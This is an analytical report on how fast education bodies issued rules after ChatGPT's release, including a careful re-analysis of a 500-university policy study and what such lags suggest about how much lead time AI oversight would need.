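# How fast schools, universities, exam boards and ministries responded to ChatGPT, and what their delays predict for oversight of later AI advances

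## What ChatGPT's release changed for schools and universities

On 30 November 2022, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed requests in conversation, and let the public use it for free. It is the best-known example of generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or code on request. A student could paste in an essay question and have a passable essay a few seconds later, and no school or university could reliably tell that essay from the student's own work. Thousands of education bodies, from single schools to national ministries, faced this problem from the same day, but they responded at very different speeds. Because the starting point is so easy to date, those speeds are useful for forecasting how governments will cope with later advances in AI.

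OpenAI did not expect much of ChatGPT's launch. Its announcement (OpenAI, 2022) presented ChatGPT as a research preview to collect users' feedback. According to a press account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2023), some employees bet on how many people would try it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT passed a million users in five days and 100 million monthly users within two months, as Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues noted in *Perception, performance, and detectability of conversational artificial intelligence across 32 university courses* (2023).

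### What it could do with an essay question

By the end of December 2022, physicists at Durham University had tested AI-written answers on a real assessment from their department, which asked five questions on the history and philosophy of physics and allowed up to 300 words for each answer. For *The Death of the Short-Form Physics Essay in the Coming AI Revolution* (Yeadon, Inyang and colleagues, 2022), they generated ten full sets of answers, left the wording unedited, and had five people mark them independently. The average mark was 71%, which is a first-class mark in Britain and also what students on the module usually get. Two plagiarism checkers gave the essays scores of 2% and 7%, low enough to pass as original work. The comparison with students is rough because their average came from the whole module, not the same questions. Most of the essays also came from ChatGPT's sibling model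 text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had released only days before ChatGPT.

School essays gave a similar result. In *A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays* (Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues, 2023), 111 German secondary-school teachers rated essays on 90 topics without being told who or what had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 6, the students' essays averaged 3.69 and those from the ordinary version of ChatGPT averaged 4.36. The students were writing in a second language, which probably explains some of the gap. But ChatGPT also scored higher on logic and coverage of the topic, where a native speaker has no obvious advantage.

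ChatGPT was much weaker at some other kinds of homework. Ibrahim and colleagues collected ten questions from each of 32 courses at New York University Abu Dhabi and had graders mark a mix of student and ChatGPT answers. ChatGPT matched or beat the students in nine courses, including data structures, biopsychology and an introduction to public policy, but in none of the mathematics or economics courses. OpenAI had warned at launch that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible-sounding answers that were wrong, and such errors hurt a student far more in a calculation than in an essay on whether schools should teach cooperation or competition.

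ChatGPT mainly damaged written work that students did without supervision. Much of this was coursework and other marked work that schools and exam boards call non-exam assessment, where the teacher sees only the finished text. Before ChatGPT, a student who wanted to cheat could copy, in which case plagiarism software might find the source, or hire a ghostwriter, which took money and time. ChatGPT was free, and its text was new, so the software had no source to find. Programs designed to detect AI writing did not solve the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the detectors they tried both flagged human writing as AI and missed text from ChatGPT. When the text was deliberately disguised, the detectors missed 95% of ChatGPT's answers.

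Universities were more exposed in 2022 than they would have been a few years earlier, because the COVID-19 pandemic had pushed exams online and into students' homes. Many universities kept them there, partly to save money and partly because students liked them. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) added 63 AI-written submissions to 1,134 from students in real take-home psychology exams at the University of Reading, without telling the markers. The markers missed 94% of the AI submissions, whose grades averaged about half a classification higher than the students'. The researchers used GPT-4, which was stronger than the model ChatGPT launched with and was not public until March 2023, so the figure describes the second half of 2023 better than the first weeks after ChatGPT's release. However,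 they submitted its text almost unedited, with no attempt to disguise it.

An exam in a hall, with pens and an invigilator, was about as secure in December 2022 as it had been in November.

### More an access jump than a capability jump

AI can suddenly start to matter to an institution in two ways. In a capability jump, AI becomes able to do important new tasks within a short period. In an access jump, an ability that AI already has becomes cheap and easy for many people to use. The two can look identical to a school, because in both cases students have a tool they did not have the week before, but they differ in how predictable they were.

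ChatGPT mostly made language models easier to access. GPT-3, an earlier model, dates from 2020, and from the middle of that year OpenAI sold developers access through an API, which lets other companies' software send text to a model and get text back. Nine months after the API opened, OpenAI reported more than 300 applications using GPT-3 and an output of 4.5 billion words a day (*GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps*, 2021). Developers had to join a waiting list until 18 November 2021, when OpenAI (2021) abolished it and directed newcomers to the Playground, a web page where they could type a prompt and read the result. A lecturer in a supported country could therefore have tried GPT-3 on essay questions a year before ChatGPT came out.

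The people who built ChatGPT described it in much the same way. Heaven (2023) interviewed four of them for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, in MIT Technology Review. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on getting models to do what users want, said it was "not a fundamentally more capable model" than its predecessors, and that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. John Schulman, a co-founder, said standard tests showed no great difference in raw ability, but ChatGPT was more accessible and usable. The underlying model had finished training in early 2022. OpenAI then added a chat window and extra training, in which people wrote sample conversations and ranked the model's replies, so that users could get what they wanted without much careful prompting. Schulman gave Kara Manke of UC Berkeley the same explanation for ChatGPT's popularity, though he thought it might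 also have made things up slightly less often than earlier models.

The point should not be pushed too far, partly because that last remark came from OpenAI. Companies usually talk up their products, which makes this modesty believable, but OpenAI also had a motive for it, since releasing ChatGPT added little risk if it could do little that was new. Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed studies that had compared ChatGPT with earlier language models on exam questions, and every one of them found a clear improvement. The Durham result shows that a student could get first-class essays without the chat window, but it used a model from the last days of November 2022, and what GPT-3 would have scored on that module in 2021 is unknown. ChatGPT probably brought a modest gain in ability and an enormous gain in access.

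GPT-4 was a real advance in ability when it came out in March 2023, but it made only a modest difference to a typical school essay. The German teachers gave its essays 4.68, compared with 4.36 for the earlier model's and 3.69 for the students'. The larger gap was between the students and the earlier model, which students could already use for free in December 2022.

The distinction matters for forecasting because an access jump leaves time to prepare. Some people are already using the ability, so others can examine it before it spreads. A few did, and published warnings before ChatGPT's release, but most institutions were still unprepared. In *After a year of ChatGPT*, Mariët Westermann (2023), then head of New York University Abu Dhabi, wrote that the most surprising thing about ChatGPT was how much it surprised people, including those at universities, when most research universities had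 studied and used AI for years.

### How fast students took it up

Students took up generative AI quickly, but not immediately. The first surveys date from spring 2023. Chalmers' *Students positive towards AI, but uncertain about what counts as cheating* gives results from an open survey that the Swedish technical university spread through social media and student organisations. Campus Technology's *More than Half of Students Will Use AI Writing Tools* reports a poll of students and staff in the United States by the consultancy Tyton Partners. Later surveys are better for tracing change. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2025) reports a survey at Middlebury College, a small, selective college in Vermont, which asked users when they had started. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports the third in a yearly series of polls of British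 undergraduates. Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* covers American students on two-year and four-year degrees.

| When | Who answered | What they reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–May 2023 | 5,894 students in Sweden | 95% knew ChatGPT; 35% used it regularly | Chalmers |
| Spring 2023 | About 2,000 US college students | Nearly half had tried AI writing tools; 27% used them at least monthly | Campus Technology |
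| December 2024–February 2025 | 634 Middlebury students | 82.7% used generative AI during the semester | Contractor and Reyes |
| October 2025 | 3,801 US college students | 57% used AI in coursework at least weekly | Gallup |
| December 2025 | 1,054 UK undergraduates | 95% used some AI tool; 94% used generative AI for assessed work | Stephenson and Armstrong |

These surveys asked different questions of differently chosen people, so the rows do not form a single curve. The Middlebury figures come closest to showing a trend. Only 9.4% of students there had started using AI for academic work before spring 2023. The share rose to about 40% by the end of that year and 82.7% by autumn 2024, and the starting dates users gave imply that it passed half in spring 2024. These figures rely on students' memories, and about a quarter of students replied. Still, the students were well ahead of the general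 public. Contractor and Reyes cite an estimate that 45% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI for any purpose by the end of 2024.

In Britain the share of undergraduates using AI in some way rose from 66% in the 2024 edition of the poll to 92% in 2025 and 95% in 2026. The 95% includes users of Grammarly, Google Translate and automatic captions on YouTube. Only 56% said they used AI to generate text, down from 64% a year earlier. The 94% for assessed work is similarly broad, since the most common use was having a concept explained, which few universities would call cheating. The share who had put AI-generated text straight into assessed work, the measure closest to the original worry, was much smaller but still rising three years after the release, from 3% in 2024 to 8% in 2025 and 12% in 2026.

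Staff took up AI tools more slowly than students. In the spring 2023 poll by Tyton Partners, nearly half of students had tried the tools, but 71% of American instructors and administrators had never used them. Many of the people who had to write rules for the tools therefore had no experience with them.

### Who decides what in education

No single body could respond to ChatGPT on behalf of education, because the power to change how students work and are assessed is split between several levels. The coursework essay for A-level history, a school-leaving qualification in England, shows how far the split can go. The teacher supervises the essay and marks it first. One of several competing exam boards writes the course specification, checks the teacher's marking and awards the grade. The boards issue shared rules on cheating through a joint council. The regulator, Ofqual, decides how much of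 the final grade, if any, may come from coursework, and the Department for Education sets the subject content. A teacher who thinks ChatGPT has made the essay worthless can watch the class more closely, but cannot replace the essay with an exam.

Universities have more freedom because in most countries they set and mark their own assessments. A lecturer can often change a task for the next term, while the university decides what counts as misconduct and what the penalty is. National quality agencies and regulators can press universities to act, but they rarely write the exam questions. In American schools, by contrast, locally run districts control the networks, the devices and much of the policy, states set standards, and federal law keeps the national government out of the curriculum.

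The first reactions to ChatGPT came from several levels of education at once. Ibrahim and colleagues list school districts that banned it, including New York City's, Australian universities that announced a return to pen-and-paper exams, and individual professors at George Washington, Rutgers and Appalachian State who gave up take-home assignments. Ministries mostly have less precise tools, which give lecturers little help in deciding what work to set. OECD's *Policies supporting responsible and systematic GenAI adoption in higher education* describes what governments and national bodies have done for universities: guidance, common approaches to buying AI tools, help with skills, and support for pilots and specialised tools.

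There is no single answer to how long education took to respond, because a response could mean different things at different levels. A professor might set a new homework task, a district might block the website, and a ministry might publish a document.

### Why forecasters find the episode useful

Institutions' responses to ChatGPT are easier to measure than their responses to most new technologies. Most technologies spread gradually, each organisation notices them at a different time, and much of the debate happens in private. ChatGPT has a release date, and many of the organisations it affected put their decisions online, with dates. It affected thousands of them, from single schools to national governments, so a forecaster can compare how very different organisations handled nearly the same problem.

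The comparison with AI oversight is imperfect, and some differences are large. A school could not make OpenAI delay or change its product, but a government might be able to. An undetected AI-written essay does little harm, and a later exam can partly correct it, but the same may not be true of an AI system that helps someone break into a power grid. Higher stakes might make officials act faster, or might slow them down by bringing in more lawyers and lobbying.

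Schools, universities, exam boards and ministries needed months or years to deal with a chatbot, which raises the question of how long the overseers of a larger AI advance would need and how far ahead they would have to hear about it. In the spring 2023 poll, nearly half of American students had already tried the tools, while 3% of institutions had a formal policy on them. Schulman told Manke that GPT-4 had already finished training when ChatGPT came out. OpenAI therefore knew about the stronger model at least three months before the public could use it, and a regulator with the right to ask could have learned of it just as early.

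## Choosing the starting date and what counts as a response

A response lag is the time between a stated starting date and a stated kind of response by an institution. Researchers have to choose both, and with ChatGPT their choices greatly affect the result. Two researchers who agree on every date in a university's files can still disagree about whether it reacted within two weeks or took six years.

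### When to start counting

The earliest possible start is when AI could first write a passable student essay. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which presented OpenAI's GPT-3 in May 2020, reported that people found it hard to tell several paragraphs of the model's text from human writing, but also that it sometimes repeated itself, contradicted itself or lost coherence over longer passages. EduRef, an education website, had professors grade GPT-3's essays alongside those of students and recent graduates. *Who writes better essays* (The Next Web, 2021) described the results as mixed, and *Automated Essay Writing* (Sharples, 2022) gave the grades. GPT-3 got a C in research methods, where the human essays got a B and a D, and a B− in law, but it failed creative writing. It could therefore probably pass in some subjects by February 2021, though this was a small test. The first-class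 marks at Durham came from a model that OpenAI released in November 2022. May 2020 is the earliest defensible start, but someone who set a higher standard might choose a date more than two years later.

The date of the first informed warning is also hard to choose, because people began warning about AI essays before AI could write decent ones. The earliest warning described below dates from January 2020. A fairer date for judging whether university leaders should have been ready is 17 May 2022, when Sharples published a warning on a London School of Economics (LSE) blog. A Twitter thread by Sharples on the same subject drew 43,000 engagements around that time, so the warning had spread well beyond specialists.

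ChatGPT's public release, on 30 November 2022, is the easiest of the four starting points to put a date on, though some people had used GPT-3 long before then. In late 2020 the business lecturer Nassim Dehouche used GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, a text-based game that ran on it, and described the results in *Plagiarism in the age of massive Generative Pre-trained Transformers (GPT-3)* (Dehouche, 2021).

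The last candidate is mass use. The investment bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 57 million users by the end of December 2022, according to ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023), and it reached 100 million in January. UBS used web-traffic data (Cyprus Mail, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, 2023), which covers everybody, not just students. Heavy use by students came later. In *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025), a yearly poll of British undergraduates, 88% said they used generative AI for assessments, up from 53% in the 2024 edition. At Middlebury, the share of students using generative AI passed half in spring 2024. "Mass use" could therefore mean January 2023 or a date about a year later.

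The right starting date depends on the question. The release date works best for comparing institutions. The ability and warning dates help show how much preparation time people wasted. The date of mass use helps show how long students worked without rules.

Changing the common start date shifts every institution's lag by the same number of months, so the ranking stays the same but the ratios between lags change. Suppose one college responds two weeks after ChatGPT's release and another after three months. Counted from release, the second took about six times as long. Counted from May 2020, they took roughly 30 and 33 months, so the difference looks small. A comparison between schools and AI regulators is therefore meaningful only if both lags start from the same kind of event.

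### The warnings before November 2022

In January 2020, Grant Jun Otsuki, who taught anthropology, predicted that AI would write essays worth a C within a few years. *OK, computer* (Otsuki, 2020) describes training GPT-2, GPT-3's weaker predecessor, on 188 student papers about a single book. Otsuki would have failed the output as it stood but thought light editing could bring it up to a C. Otsuki also thought banning such software would be "a losing battle".

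Four months later, OpenAI's GPT-3 paper listed "fraudulent academic essay writing" among possible misuses. Sharples dates Jonathan Bailey's *How teachers can prepare for AI-based writing* to the same month. Bailey, a plagiarism consultant writing for Turnitin, which sells plagiarism-detection software, told teachers to start preparing at once and argued that the technology only had to become cheaper and easier to get.

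Dehouche went further and used GPT-3 to write an academic essay on Japanese business groups. A plagiarism checker passed it as original, although Dehouche had to reject and regenerate about one sentence in ten. Dehouche's point was that academics were already late. In November 2021 Sarah Elaine Eaton, who studies academic integrity at the University of Calgary, and a colleague noted in *Artificial intelligence is getting better at writing, and universities should worry about plagiarism* that teachers and educational leaders had little guidance or policy to follow (Eaton, 2021).

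Sharples's article of May 2022, which the LSE republished in June as *AI now writes essays* (Sharples, 2022), was the most practical of these. Sharples opened with a GPT-3 essay on learning styles and asked readers what mark they would give it. He then showed that one of its references was fake and explained how anyone could sign up and generate another essay in seconds for well under a dollar. *Original essays written in seconds* repeated the warning in July in Times Higher Education, the universities' trade paper (Sharples and Pérez y Pérez, 2022). On 28 November, two days before ChatGPT came out, the Guardian published the opinion piece *Now AI can write students' essays for them, will everyone become a cheat?* (The Guardian, 2022).

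Very few institutions acted on any of this. UNESCO, the United Nations' education agency, surveyed more than 450 schools and universities in May 2023 and found that fewer than 10% had a policy or formal guidance on generative AI (DJS Research, *Less than 10% of educational institutions have formal guidance on generative AI*, 2023). ChatGPT had been out for six months by then, so hardly any can have had one before its release.

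Obscurity explains some of the inaction before the summer of 2022, but by then the warnings had reached the trade press. A better explanation is that people who tried GPT-3 were not very impressed. In August 2022, Education Week, an American newspaper for schools, asked teachers to test it for *What Do Teachers Think About an AI Model That Writes Essays?* (Kwapo, 2022). Maya Kruger, who taught 11- and 12-year-olds in Minnesota, found it better than expected but thought its literary analysis would not score especially well. Lauralyn Taylor, a high-school teacher in Detroit, found its writing generic. Both accepted that a teacher might not recognise such work as machine-written, but thought a student who relied on it would get a poor mark. Their judgement was reasonable for the text they got from a limited free trial, but four months later a newer model was earning first-class marks at Durham.

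Some of the warnings also gave people reasons to relax. Bailey expected AI to enter students' writing gradually through better grammar checkers, and told teachers that it would not arrive as "a magic button", which is close to what ChatGPT was. The main recommendation, to rethink assessment, meant a lot of work for teachers still recovering from the pandemic. It had no deadline, and in most institutions no particular person was responsible for it. Sharples told The Spinoff, a New Zealand news site, that teachers and policy makers would first say "we can't change anything" and then look for detection tools.

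Turnitin was an exception. It had been preparing for AI-written work since GPT-3 appeared in 2020, according to TechHQ's *Turnitin reassures educators with promise of AI detection software*. Its business depended on catching copied essays, so it had a much stronger reason than a university to take the warnings seriously.

Hindsight makes it easy to judge the universities too harshly. In 2021, a vice-chancellor would have had to pick these warnings out from many predictions about technology that turned out to be wrong. But a university could have tested GPT-3 on the previous year's essay questions in an afternoon, and repeated the test every few months.

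### What counts as a response

Responses to ChatGPT fall into five stages, from the weakest to the strongest. Each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. An emergency restriction is a quick measure to limit the damage, such as blocking a website or moving next month's exam into a hall. The evidence is a dated instruction or a change in the network settings, made outside the institution's usual procedure.
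2. A first rule is the first official written ban, policy or guidance on the new technology. The document needs a date, an issuer with authority over the people it addresses, and at least one sentence about what they may or should do.
3. A binding rule is one that people can be punished for breaking. To recognise it, look for a penalty and a procedure for imposing it, usually in the misconduct regulations.
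4. Practice change means that teachers, examiners or officials do something different. Documents cannot establish this unless they record the work itself, as exam papers and assignment briefs do.
5. Effective control means that the response has reduced the problem it was meant to address. That takes a measurement of the problem before and after, or a comparison with places that did not respond.

Institutions do not always go through these stages in order. The American professors who gave up take-home assignments in early 2023 changed their practice without waiting for a rule. One act can also count as two stages. A written ban is both an emergency restriction and a first rule, but an unannounced website block is only a restriction.

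The gap between a first rule and a change in practice is easy to underestimate, because a rule may never reach the people it is for. In a Gallup survey of 2,069 American teachers in February and March 2026, 82% said they had received no formal guidance on using AI in their own work, and 48% had received only informal guidance (Langreo 2026, Education Week). Some of those teachers may well work in districts that have published a policy.

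Surveys can also mislead about changes in practice. Durham University's *HEPI survey says AI use is now "near universal" amongst students* reports that 65% of British undergraduates in December 2025 thought assessments had changed significantly in response to AI. Most students then on a three-year degree had started in autumn 2023 or later, so they never sat university assessments from before ChatGPT. Comparing the same module's assignment briefs from 2022 and 2025 would be slower but more convincing.

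The University of Reading's blind test of markers is a good model for testing effective control. A university that redesigned its take-home exams could secretly submit AI-written answers to both the old and new versions. It could claim effective control if markers caught far more of the AI answers on the new version or gave them much lower marks.

### Where the time goes

A total lag has five parts:

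total lag = noticing + deciding + writing + putting into effect + checking

Noticing ends when somebody with the power to act first raises the problem, often in an email or a meeting agenda. Deciding ends when the institution chooses a course of action, and writing ends when it issues the text. Putting the rule into effect ends when staff work differently, and checking ends when someone has evidence of whether the change helped. The lag to a first rule includes only the first three parts, so it does not show how long the last two will take.

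Real institutions overlap and repeat the stages that the sum treats as separate. They start writing before they have decided, or check a rule, find that it fails and go back to deciding. The split is still useful because different remedies shorten different parts. An earlier warning reduces the time taken to notice, but not the time spent waiting for a committee that meets once a term.

Suppose a dean at an invented university raises ChatGPT with colleagues on 5 December 2022, after its release on 30 November. On 14 December the dean moves January's online exams into a hall. The teaching committee decides on 31 January to issue guidance, which appears on 1 March 2023. The university took 5 days to notice ChatGPT, 57 to decide on guidance and 29 to write it, a total of 91 days. Knowing the release date in advance would have saved five days, unless it also led the committee to meet earlier.

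The university then amends its misconduct regulations from 1 September 2023. By 1 October 2024, a check of assignment briefs shows that most modules with a take-home essay have replaced or redesigned it. On 1 June 2026, a blind test shows that AI-written answers do much worse than before. The table gives the university's lag for every combination of start and response, rounded to the nearest month except in the first row. Lags for ability start at the end of May 2020, and lags for mass use start at the end of January 2023.

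| Response | From ability (May 2020) | From warning (17 May 2022) | From release (30 November 2022) | From mass use (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency restriction | 30 months | 7 months | 2 weeks | 7 weeks early |
| First rule | 33 months | 9 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| Binding rule | 39 months | 15 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| Practice change | 52 months | 28 months | 22 months | 20 months |
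| Effective control | 72 months | 48 months | 42 months | 40 months |

A press officer could truthfully say that this university acted seven weeks before ChatGPT reached mass use, and a critic that it took six years to get AI-written essays under control. Counting from Otsuki's warning instead of Sharples's would add 28 months to the second column.

### Errors in counting responses

The most common shortcut is to search universities' websites and treat whatever is there as policy. *Waiting, Banning, and Embracing* (Xiao, Chen and Bao, 2023) looked for ChatGPT policies at the top 500 universities in a world ranking, and counted a policy if the official website stated it clearly. This method makes a large study possible, and anyone can check the result. But the paper's "embrace" category includes some universities that had no university-wide restriction, and a page that leaves everything to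 individual lecturers is a very weak response. Website searches also miss rules that only staff can see, and editors often overwrite an old page without keeping its date.

Surveying institutions has other problems. In UNESCO's survey, 13% of universities and 7% of schools had guidance, but about 40% of those with guidance had given it only orally, which would not count as a first rule here. The respondents also belonged to UNESCO's own networks, so they may have been more alert than most. Tyton Partners' figure of 3% for the United States that spring counted only formal policies. The samples differ too much for a direct comparison, but "guidance" is clearly a lower bar than "formal policy", and treating the two as equivalent will mislead people. A careful dataset records who issued each text, whom it binds and what happens to someone who ignores it.

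Speed is also a poor measure of quality when the first rule does not last. New York City's schools were among the first to ban ChatGPT, so a table of first rules would rank them near the top even though they later dropped the ban. The simplest remedy is to record when each rule ended and to report a second lag, measured to the first rule that lasted at least a year. Withdrawing a rule does not always mean that it failed, though, because a district may announce a three-month ban to give itself time to write a better rule, and then write one.

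An institution without a rule may still have been paying attention to ChatGPT. Xiao and colleagues found that most universities in their sample were waiting to see what happened. For some that was probably sensible, since a detailed rule written in December 2022 could have been out of date when GPT-4 arrived in March 2023. Volt's *Higher Ed Grapples with AI's Impact* describes institutions that chose general guidelines over fixed rules for the same reason.

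A decision to wait is hard to tell from inaction, because both leave the website empty. Meeting minutes from the time that give a reason for waiting and a date to revisit the question are good evidence of a decision, but an explanation offered two years later is not. When a university did decide to wait, a researcher should record the date of that decision separately and treat the first rule as a censored observation, meaning that its lag is known only to exceed a certain length. Even if the university was right to wait, that decision gave students no written rule to follow.

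## Estimating how long universities took to issue rules

*Waiting, Banning, and Embracing* provides the most detailed record of when universities issued rules, based on a search of 500 top-ranked universities' websites. Among universities with a ChatGPT policy that the researchers could date, the median lag from ChatGPT's release was 113 days, or just under four months. That figure understates how long a typical university took to issue its first rule, because nearly three-quarters of the universities still had no policy when the researchers stopped looking. The same data suggest a typical lag of about nine months, and surveys of less famous institutions suggest a much longer one.

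### What 500 websites showed by May 2023

The researchers took their sample from the 2022 QS World University Rankings, a commercial league table, and stopped collecting data on 2 May 2023, 153 days after ChatGPT's release. By then 132 of the universities, in 22 countries and regions, had a policy, and the researchers could date 126 of them. Of those 126, none were issued in December 2022, nine in January, 28 in February, 44 in March, 41 in April and four on the first two days of May. The lags ranged from 34 to 153 days, with a mean of 107.

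Aarhus University in Denmark was first. On 3 January 2023, it told students they could not use ChatGPT in exams, even if their instructor allowed it. Harvard issued guidance to its faculty on 20 January. Students generally could not use AI tools in assessed work, but colleges and individual instructors could decide otherwise. On 21 January, New York University announced essentially no university-wide restrictions on AI tools and said it expected teachers to tell students what they could use in each course.

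The paper sorts every policy into one of two groups, and these early examples show how rough the sorting is. It counts a university as having "banned" ChatGPT if the university prohibited it in at least one activity, and as having "embraced" it if students could use it within the ordinary rules on honesty or if the university had set no specific restriction. This puts Harvard and New York University in different groups, although students at both had to find out what their instructor allowed. The main difference between the two policies was the rule that applied if the instructor said nothing.

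By this definition, 43 universities (33%) banned ChatGPT and 89 (67%) embraced it. Only 14 of the bans were strict, meaning they applied even to exams where students could use other aids. The other 29 let instructors make exceptions. *Waiting, Banning, and Embracing* replaced "embraced" with the fairer word "allowed" in its revised abstract of June 2023.

The policies also differed in how binding they were. Nineteen universities had written guidelines for students, and 40 had written them for instructors, often with sample wording for a syllabus. The researchers found that 34 universities had amended their rules on academic misconduct, as Cambridge did in April 2023 when it classed AI-written content as not the student's own work. These amendments are the closest thing in the data to binding rules, since misconduct rules normally carry penalties. After five months, about 26% of the universities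 had some kind of policy, but only about 7% had clearly tied AI to their misconduct rules.

The paper has a few inconsistencies in its counts, but they hardly affect the overall result. It gives the share of universities with a policy as 26.35% in one place and 26.53% in another, and the number of policies as 132 in most places but 133 in one. The sample probably contained 501 universities, because 132 out of 501 is 26.35% and the ranks in the data run to 501. The researchers also write that they counted the day of ChatGPT's release in each lag, but their figures of 34 and 153 days exclude that day.

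Possible errors in some of the dates may matter slightly more. Both Swiss policies, the only Chilean one and the earliest Japanese one have a lag of 122 days, which dates them to 1 April 2023, a Saturday. The researchers may have entered the first of the month where a webpage gave only the month. If so, they understated some lags by up to four weeks.

### Which universities moved first

The differences between countries were large, as this selection from the paper's figures shows.

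| Country or region | Universities in the sample | With a policy by 2 May 2023 | Mean lag of those with a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 6 | 5 (83%) | 108 days |
| Australia | 26 | 18 (69%) | 112 days |
| Denmark | 5 | 3 (60%) | 91 days |
| Canada | 17 | 9 (53%) | 107 days |
| United States | 87 | 43 (49%) | 99 days |
| United Kingdom | 49 | 23 (47%) | 111 days |
| Japan | 16 | 7 (44%) | 134 days |
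| Netherlands | 13 | 5 (38%) | 88 days |
| France | 11 | 1 (9%) | 113 days |
| Germany | 31 | 2 (6%) | 115 days |
| Mainland China | 26 | 0 | none |

The paper's text puts Japan among the countries where under 10% of universities had a policy, but its table shows 7 of 16 Japanese universities with one. The United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada accounted for 70% of policies. The researchers counted universities in mainland China, Russia and Iran as having no policy, noting that these countries had banned ChatGPT nationally.

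The paper concludes from the mean lags that universities in Europe and North America responded faster than others, but those means leave out universities that had not yet responded. The Dutch mean of 88 days, the shortest, covers only five of 13 universities, because the other eight had no policy. The Australian mean was longer, at 112 days, yet more than half of Australian universities had a policy by the end of April, while the Dutch had not reached half when the study ended. The share of universities with a policy is therefore a better measure than the mean lag for comparing countries' speed. Continental Europe does badly on that measure. Germany and France had three policies between them, and the 26 universities in Italy and Spain had none.

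Higher-ranked universities were also more likely to have a policy. By 2 May, about half of the top 100 had one, compared with about a third of those ranked 101 to 200 and 13% of those ranked 401 to 500.

To separate these influences, the researchers ran a logistic regression, which estimates how different factors change the odds of a yes-or-no event. Their data had nearly 70,000 rows, one for each university on each day until it issued a policy or the study ended. Universities that had not issued a policy stayed in the data until the end, so this method, unlike the average lag, accounts for the censored observations.

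Universities in English-speaking countries had about 2.9 times the daily odds of issuing a policy. An extra ten points on the ranking's 100-point scale of academic reputation raised the odds by about 20%, and an extra ten points on Google's index of searches for "ChatGPT" raised them by nearly 60%. Overall rank had no clear additional effect once the model included reputation, as expected given how closely the two are related. Universities were not detectably more likely to issue a policy when more universities in their own country already had one, which is mild evidence against the idea that they were simply copying their neighbours.

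The result for Google searches is statistically the strongest but hard to interpret. The paper calls it a measure of "sentiment", but people search for things they fear as well as things they like. Searches and policies also both became more common over time, so the association may partly reflect that shared trend. The estimate for English-speaking countries is hard to interpret because the model already adjusts for each country separately. That adjustment would normally absorb any effect of language, and the paper does not explain how it separated the two.

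A second regression, on what made a university with a policy choose a ban, is weaker still because it covers only 126 universities. It links bans to more staff per student, more citations of the university's research and being in an English-speaking country, though the last two results fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It also suggests that a university was less likely to ban ChatGPT if others in its country had already done so. The raw counts show the opposite pattern for language. In the five countries classed as English-speaking in the regression (the four above and New Zealand), 28% of the policies were bans, compared with 44% elsewhere. Forecasters should probably ignore the language finding because, although a model can reverse a raw difference for good reasons, this one includes many country adjustments and few universities.

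### Why 113 days is not the typical lag

The researchers stopped collecting data on day 153, so they could not record a lag of more than 153 days. The median of 113 days covers only the 132 universities that had issued rules by then. The other 368 of the 500, about 74%, are censored observations, and their lags are all longer than any included in the median.

The estimated typical lag grows the longer the study runs, even though no university has changed its behaviour. If the study had stopped at the end of February, it would have had 37 dated policies, with a median release date in February. If it had stopped at the end of March, it would have had 81, with a median in early March. It actually stopped on 2 May, and the median was 23 March.

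The remedy is to calculate the share of all universities that had a policy by each date. For each month, the last column of the table below shows how many of the universities without a policy at the start of the month issued one during it.

| Month | New policies | Share of all 500 with a policy by month's end | Share of the remainder that issued one |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
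| January 2023 | 9 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| February 2023 | 28 | 7.4% | 5.7% |
| March 2023 | 44 | 16.2% | 9.5% |
| April 2023 | 41 | 24.4% | 9.8% |

The four policies from early May bring the total to 25.2%. The curve omits the six policies without dates, so it is at most 1.2 percentage points too low.

The true median lag is the time by which half of all the universities had a policy. The curve had only reached a quarter when the study ended, so the data show that the median was more than 153 days but not how much more. Going further takes an assumption. The simplest is that universities without a policy kept issuing them at the rate of March and April, when nearly 10% of the remainder did so each month. At the end of April 75.6% of the universities had no policy, and at April's rate 90.2% of those would still have none a month later. After four more months the share without a policy would be:

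0.756 × 0.902 × 0.902 × 0.902 × 0.902 = 0.50

Half of the universities would then have had a policy by the end of August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release. The researchers did not make this extrapolation themselves, and it depends heavily on the monthly rate. Half would have had a policy after about 13 months if the rate had fallen to 5%, or after seven and a half months if it had risen to 15%.

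The rate at which universities issued rules could have fallen or risen after May. The universities most eager to act had already issued theirs, and the rest ranked lower on average and were less often in English-speaking countries, so the rate could well have dropped. Many universities also do little committee work in July and August. On the other hand, a new academic year is an obvious deadline for new rules, and a university that had spent the spring drafting might have published in September. Leaving out the 45 universities in mainland China, Russia and Iran, most of which probably had little reason to write a ChatGPT policy, shortens the estimate to a little over eight months. Nine months is a reasonable central guess, but seven or thirteen would not be surprising.

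About half of the top 100 universities had a policy by 2 May, so their median lag was about five months, with no extrapolation needed. That is still longer than 113 days, even though these universities were among the richest and most closely watched in the world.

Other studies of early policies can mislead in the same way. Dabis and Csáki (2024), in *AI and ethics*, examined the first responses of 30 leading universities between May and July 2023. They deliberately chose universities that had already published guidance, which made sense because they wanted to study its content. But an average lag calculated from those 30 would leave out slow universities entirely. Dabis and Csáki note that separate AI guidelines were not yet widespread at the time, which fits a curve that was still below half.

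### What broader surveys found

The best test of the nine-month estimate would be to search the same 500 websites for pages dated between May and September 2023. *How Colleges and Universities are Adopting AI in Higher Education* (Chan, 2026) used a similar sample, checking the websites of 100 top-ranked universities between January and May 2026. It reports that all 100 had an AI task force or committee, but it does not give the share with a university-wide policy, so it does not show whether the estimate is right.

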